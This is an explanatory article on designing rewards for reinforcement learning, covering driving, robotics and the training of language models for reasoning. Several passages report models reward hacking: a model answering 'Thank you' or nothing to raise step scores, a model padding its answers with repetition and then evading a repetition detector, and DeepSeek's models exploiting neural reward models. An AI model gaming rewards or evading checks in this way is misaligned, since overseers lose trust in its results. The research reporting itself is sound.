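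Knox and colleagues did this calculation for all nine rewards and compared the results with accident statistics. Even the strictest reward would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards. The calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

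A designer may have a reason to set a low crash penalty, because an untrained car penalized too heavily for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves, so that the final reward still reflects how safe the car has to be.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues used trial and error. This can make a later comparison of algorithms unfair, because the reward suits whichever algorithm the designers used while adjusting it. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping that the designer keeps separate from the task reward. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one to help the chosen algorithm learn.

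Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. One of them, comparing a crash with a parked car, takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but others are harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour. Apart from the eight checks, the review found no comprehensive method for validating such rewards.

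### What the alternatives cost

A sparse reward also requires some design work, especially on a real robot, where the designer has to define success from sensor readings. Vasan and colleagues ended an episode when the target filled a set share of the camera image, from 1.5% for one robot to about 25% for another. These thresholds are easier to choose than the weights of a five-term reward, but a poorly chosen one could still count a near miss as a success.

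An exploration bonus spares the designer much of the thinking but requires more computation. The designer often has to search for the bonus coefficient, and the best values in the MiniGrid experiments ranged from 1 to 0.000001. Trying 44 combinations with five runs each would take 220 training runs, which may be acceptable in a fast simulator but is not feasible on most physical robots.

A curriculum mainly requires the designer to provide easier tasks or control where episodes start. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants to make one particular molecule but would first have to specify several easier ones. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, half the training episodes for lifting a box began with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers couldn't train the arm otherwise. They later found that they didn't need to start episodes this way if the target was sometimes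 on the table and sometimes in the air. Varying the target is much easier on a physical robot than having somebody put the box into the gripper before each of those episodes.

Human comparisons can take little time by this standard. Torne and colleagues' kitchen task needed less than four hours of volunteers' time in total. But the people have to be available while the agent trains, and a new task needs new comparisons. Language models can do much of the work of writing a dense reward, but this requires many more training runs, and someone still has to define success.

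| Approach | Human input | Compute | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward alone | A test of success and a suitable time limit | Low if random actions sometimes succeed, otherwise prohibitive | The agent never reaches the goal |
| Hand-written dense reward | Knowledge of the task, repeated revisions and checks for loopholes | At least one training run per revision | The agent collects intermediate rewards without finishing, or the reward suits only one algorithm |
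| Dense reward written by a language model | A task description, details of the simulator and a measure of success | From a few training runs to several hundred per task | The model misreads the interface or rewards routine behaviour too heavily |
| Potential-based shaping | A score for every state and correct handling of the end of each episode | Little more than for the task reward | A poor score slows learning |
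| Exploration bonus | A choice of formula and a range of coefficients to try | A search over coefficients, often for each task | The agent pursues novelty that has nothing to do with the task |
| Curriculum | Easier tasks, or an environment that the designer can reset or adjust | Training on intermediate tasks, sometimes with extra agents to set them | Training moves on too soon or drifts away from the intended task |
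| Human comparisons that steer exploration | About a hundred to a few thousand quick judgements per task | Training one policy and a small model of the judgements | A consistent mistake keeps sending the agent to the wrong place |

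## The same choice in training language models

A language model solving a maths problem may write thousands of words before anyone can tell whether its answer is right. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe how this fits the usual learning loop. The state is the question plus everything written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of one), which is then added to the state. The reward is usually zero until the text ends, and γ is usually 1.

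Comparing a model's final answer with a known correct one gives a sparse reward, while scoring each step of its reasoning gives a dense one. With code, the designer can reward only programs that pass every test, or reward each program in proportion to the number of tests it passes.

### What step scores add

A final-answer reward gives every step of a solution the same credit. If a model writes nine sound steps and makes a mistake in the tenth, training makes all ten less likely. Training also reinforces a faulty argument that happens to end in the correct number. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "right answer for the wrong reason" problem, and adds that judging individual steps takes much more work.

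A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a solution. It learns from solutions in which people, or sometimes programs, have marked the steps as right or wrong. Even when every attempt at a question fails, it can score a nearly correct solution above a hopeless one, while a reward based only on the final answer would teach the language model nothing. It also needs no answer key once it is trained.

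Step scores are useful for choosing between finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, and applied it to 1,024 answers per question from another model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single answer was correct 42.4% of the time. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy to 57.4%, and choosing the answer with the best step scores raised it to 62.6%. Training is a harder test for the scorer, because it changes the model's solutions to raise their scores.

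### DeepSeek's reasons for checking only the answer

The best-known case for the sparse reward comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes training a model called R1-Zero with two rule-based rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The training method, GRPO, scores each answer against the average for its group. Once every answer in a group has the right format, the format reward cancels out and only correctness affects the score.

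R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already argued that rule-based checks resist manipulation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's failed attempts, adds that step scores were dropped partly because single steps in general reasoning are hard to define and intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness.

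The objection about hacking applies to learned reward models in general, including those that judge only the final answer. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey, claims that R1's success demonstrates that step scoring is more open to hacking than outcome scoring. R1's success can't demonstrate this, because R1-Zero's outcome reward was a fixed rule that couldn't drift or misjudge as a network can. DeepSeek later used a network to score the helpfulness of R1's answers, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the researchers had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Their experience is stronger evidence for choosing rules over learned judges than for choosing sparse rewards over dense ones.

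DeepSeek did accept one form of shaping. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so in training R1 they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

### How a sum of step scores goes wrong

Training usually adds up the step scores, as it would any other reward. Cheng and colleagues show the effect of this on one wrong solution, which had three steps of thinking about the problem and then six of solving it. The scorer correctly gave negative scores to the incorrect steps.

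| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Cheng and colleagues' alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training makes a step more likely if its value in the third column is positive, so summing the scores encourages the thinking steps and discourages the solving steps. The model would have earned 2.71 by stopping after the third step, but the whole attempt earned 2.54. Models trained this way learned to think about problems without solving them. The agent that stepped back and forth near its goal had the same incentive. If each score instead measured the change in the chance of a correct answer, the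 scores would cancel as they do in potential-based shaping.

Cheng and colleagues' alternative treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. It multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight

wᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results. The table uses T = 1. In training they used T = 0.1, which would put about 82% of the weight on step 7, the worst one. Extra good steps then add almost nothing.

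With the ordinary sum, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths tests, down from 39.5% before training. The alternative stayed stable for much longer and worked well on three models. In the last column, the model received step scores on every problem and a final-answer reward on a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores and some answers |
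|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores alone worked about as well as training with final-answer scores, and it didn't need an answer key. Training with step scores also reached the same accuracy on one test in about 30% of the training steps. Dense rewards often have the same speed advantage in games and robotics.

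The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks because 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over final answers alone come from a single test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The figures also come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect any drop in accuracy later in training.

It did go wrong when the reward consisted only of step scores. After 270 steps, the scores rose sharply while the number of correct answers fell. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't depend on whether a solution follows. Final-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this, but training with the ordinary sum collapsed at step 25 with or without them.

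A correct final answer can also hide bad behaviour. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still reached the correct answer. The checker rewarded these solutions, the scorer didn't penalise them, and training collapsed within five steps. The researchers tried marking solutions wrong when a detector found repetition, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

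Other methods derive the step scores from final answers, so nobody has to label steps. They train a model to predict whether a whole solution is correct and then divide its prediction among the steps. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits one such method, which keeps updating the scorer during training, with reducing reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues object that these methods still rely heavily on checked answers. That reliance does add expense, but it probably also makes the scores harder to exploit.

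### Partial credit for code

Test results can provide a dense reward without a learned judge. Suppose a model must write a program that decides whether a number is prime, and seven of the ten tests use composite numbers. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a program that always answers "no" earns 0.7, more than a genuine attempt that passes six. If only a perfect program earns a reward, both get zero and the model learns nothing from either.

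### What counts as new in a piece of text

An exploration bonus for text needs a definition of novelty. Two long solutions are almost never identical word for word, so a bonus for new text would reward every solution equally. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried converting each solution into a list of numbers and counting how many fell into the same region. This failed because most solutions fell into the same region or its neighbours, so few counted as new.

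They then used the model's own surprise as the bonus:

b = −(1/n) × Σ log pₜ

Here n is the number of tokens in the solution, and pₜ is the probability the model gave the t-th token before writing it. The bonus is 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. The bonus would be even larger for gibberish, so they capped it at a fraction of the size of the task reward.

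Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the cap is 0.5. A familiar correct solution earns about 1.1 and a surprising one 1.5. A wrong solution earns about −0.9 if the model was confident and −0.5 if it wasn't. Every correct solution still earns more than any wrong one, but the model gains most from surprising correct solutions and loses most from confident mistakes.

Their second bonus gives the model several estimates of its chance of success, each trained on different examples, and rewards it for writing text on which the estimates disagree. They tested both bonuses on a model with four billion parameters.

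| Training method | Average on four tests, one attempt | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% | 20.8% | 41.9% |
| GRPO with surprise bonus | 50.6% | 23.3% | 48.5% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| PPO with 4 estimates | 48.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% |
| PPO with 16 estimates | 48.6% | 20.5% | 41.9% |

The improvements are modest. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the surprise bonus's gain from 41.9% to 48.5% amounts to about two more problems.

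The gain also depended on removing the bonus partway through training. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Accuracy over 16 attempts fell on all three tests where the researchers measured it. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly.

### Counting answers

Novelty is easier to count if it depends only on the final answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that its models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a typical question, even over many attempts. The bonus for an answer can therefore be 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question.

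They wanted the bonus because training on correctness makes a model's answers less varied, which matters to anyone who can sample many answers and check them. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% however many times it tries. A model with a 10% chance of solving each question scores 10% with one attempt but about 97% with 32.

Song and colleagues compared the answers a model produced during training with an equal number of answers from the untrained model. The model in training solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved. A question with no correct answers provides no learning signal, so the loss of variety must have spread from the questions the model had solved.

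The plain count bonus helped models solve more of their training questions but didn't reliably improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suggest that the model wasted attempts on answers already marked wrong. Repeating an action makes sense if its reward is random, as in many games, but one check settles whether an answer is correct.

They tried two main alternatives. The first subtracts a constant from the count bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time and a penalty after that. They switch the bonus off if every answer in the group is correct, since it would otherwise penalise the model for being reliably right. The second penalises an answer for appearing more than once in the same group, regardless of how often it appeared in earlier groups. The table gives accuracy at the end of training with one attempt and with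 32, averaged over several maths tests and three runs.

| Model and training questions | No bonus | Count bonus | Count minus a constant | Penalty for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easy | 21.5% / 39.5% | 23.3% / 42.5% | 22.8% / 41.7% | 23.8% / 42.6% |
| Llama, medium | 19.6% / 36.2% | 20.8% / 38.8% | 24.2% / 39.3% | 22.7% / 41.0% |
| Qwen, easy | 38.1% / 59.3% | 37.2% / 58.2% | 39.1% / 57.8% | 38.2% / 61.0% |
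| Qwen, medium | 39.9% / 58.0% | 39.2% / 58.0% | 41.9% / 58.9% | 41.2% / 59.4% |

Subtracting a constant gave the best single-attempt accuracy in three of the four rows, and the penalty for repeats gave the best accuracy over 32 attempts in all four. But the bonuses seem to preserve variety more than they create it. At its best point during training, the Llama model without a bonus reached 47.4% over 32 attempts on the medium questions, well above every figure in that row. The model with the penalty for repeats reached 46.9% at its best point. For someone who cared mainly about repeated attempts, training without a bonus and stopping earlier could therefore have worked as well.

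Other methods define exploration differently. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped term based on entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and claims improvements even when the model is allowed many attempts. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) measures variety across whole solutions, arguing that varying single tokens explores too locally. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) finds the points in a solution where the model was most uncertain and starts new attempts from there. This resembles Go-Explore and provides feedback on intermediate steps without a scorer.

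### Models that set and mark their own problems

A language model can also write its own curriculum. In Absolute Zero (2025), one model writes and solves short programming problems, and running the code shows whether its answers are right. R-Zero (2025) uses two copies of a model. One writes questions and gets the highest reward when about half of the other's answers to a question agree. The other then trains on these questions, treating its most common answer to each as correct. Both methods resemble the self-play between Alice and Bob.

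Absolute Zero can drift towards useless problems, but running the code still checks the answers independently of the model. R-Zero instead rewards agreement with the most common answer, so it rewards correct answers only when the most common one is right.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 45% of the time and the most common wrong answer 35% of the time. Rewarding agreement among its answers pushes it towards the correct one. If the percentages are reversed, the same reward pushes it towards the wrong one. The reward curve looks equally good in both cases, but in the second, accuracy can fall from 35% to zero as agreement rises from 45% to 100%.

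The gap between a model's scores with single answers and with majority votes shows roughly how much it could gain by learning to give its majority answer every time. R1-Zero got 77.9% on the AIME with single answers and 86.7% with majority votes. If nothing else changed, it would gain 8.8 points and become consistently wrong on the other 13.3% of problems. The model that scored 57.4% on MATH by majority vote would become consistently wrong on 42.6%. These figures aren't strict limits, because practice on one question can improve the majority answer to another. But R-Zero's question writer is trained to write questions that split the answers, and a majority vote is least reliable on those.

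Rewarding the model's confidence has a similar weakness. Dai and colleagues found that early in ordinary GRPO training, their model was more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones. This difference shrank and then vanished as training continued, even though the task reward depended only on correctness. A reward for confidence would then no longer favour correct solutions. The surprise bonus, which in effect rewards low confidence, preserved the difference.

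Gains from such internal rewards also need a control experiment. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. An improvement in one of these models therefore doesn't show that rewarding agreement or confidence caused it. Comparing the internal reward with a random one, and testing models from another family, would give better evidence of whether the internal reward helped.

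### What carries over from games and robots

The biggest difference from the earlier tasks is that a language model starts with some ability. Its training text contained much mathematics and code, so, as the DeepSeek researchers note, it can produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. At R1-Zero's initial accuracy of 15.6%, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success 93% of the time if all problems were equally hard. An agent choosing at random in the 20-place corridor would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding in 16 attempts. A sparse reward can therefore be enough to train a language model even when it would be hopeless for the random agent.

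This advantage disappears when the problems are too hard for the pretrained model, as they were for the 14-billion-parameter model that tried to fix software bugs. Song and colleagues collected 996 questions that a Llama model failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Exploration bonuses helped the model solve more of them during training, but none of the methods meaningfully improved its test scores.

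Returning to an earlier state is also much easier in text than on a robot. The state is only the text, so an agent can restart from any unfinished solution. Methods that restart an agent partway through a task, including reverse curricula, should therefore need no special equipment, though they still need good starting points.

A language model can produce random text, and a bonus for surprise would reward this without limit, just as it would reward an agent for watching television static. The undiscounted reward for a correct answer resembles the one in Sutton and Barto's maze, where the robot gained nothing by escaping sooner. R1-Zero's solutions grew steadily longer during training. Much of the added length was useful because it let the model check its work, but DeepSeek's researchers report that R1 still reasons too long about simple questions.
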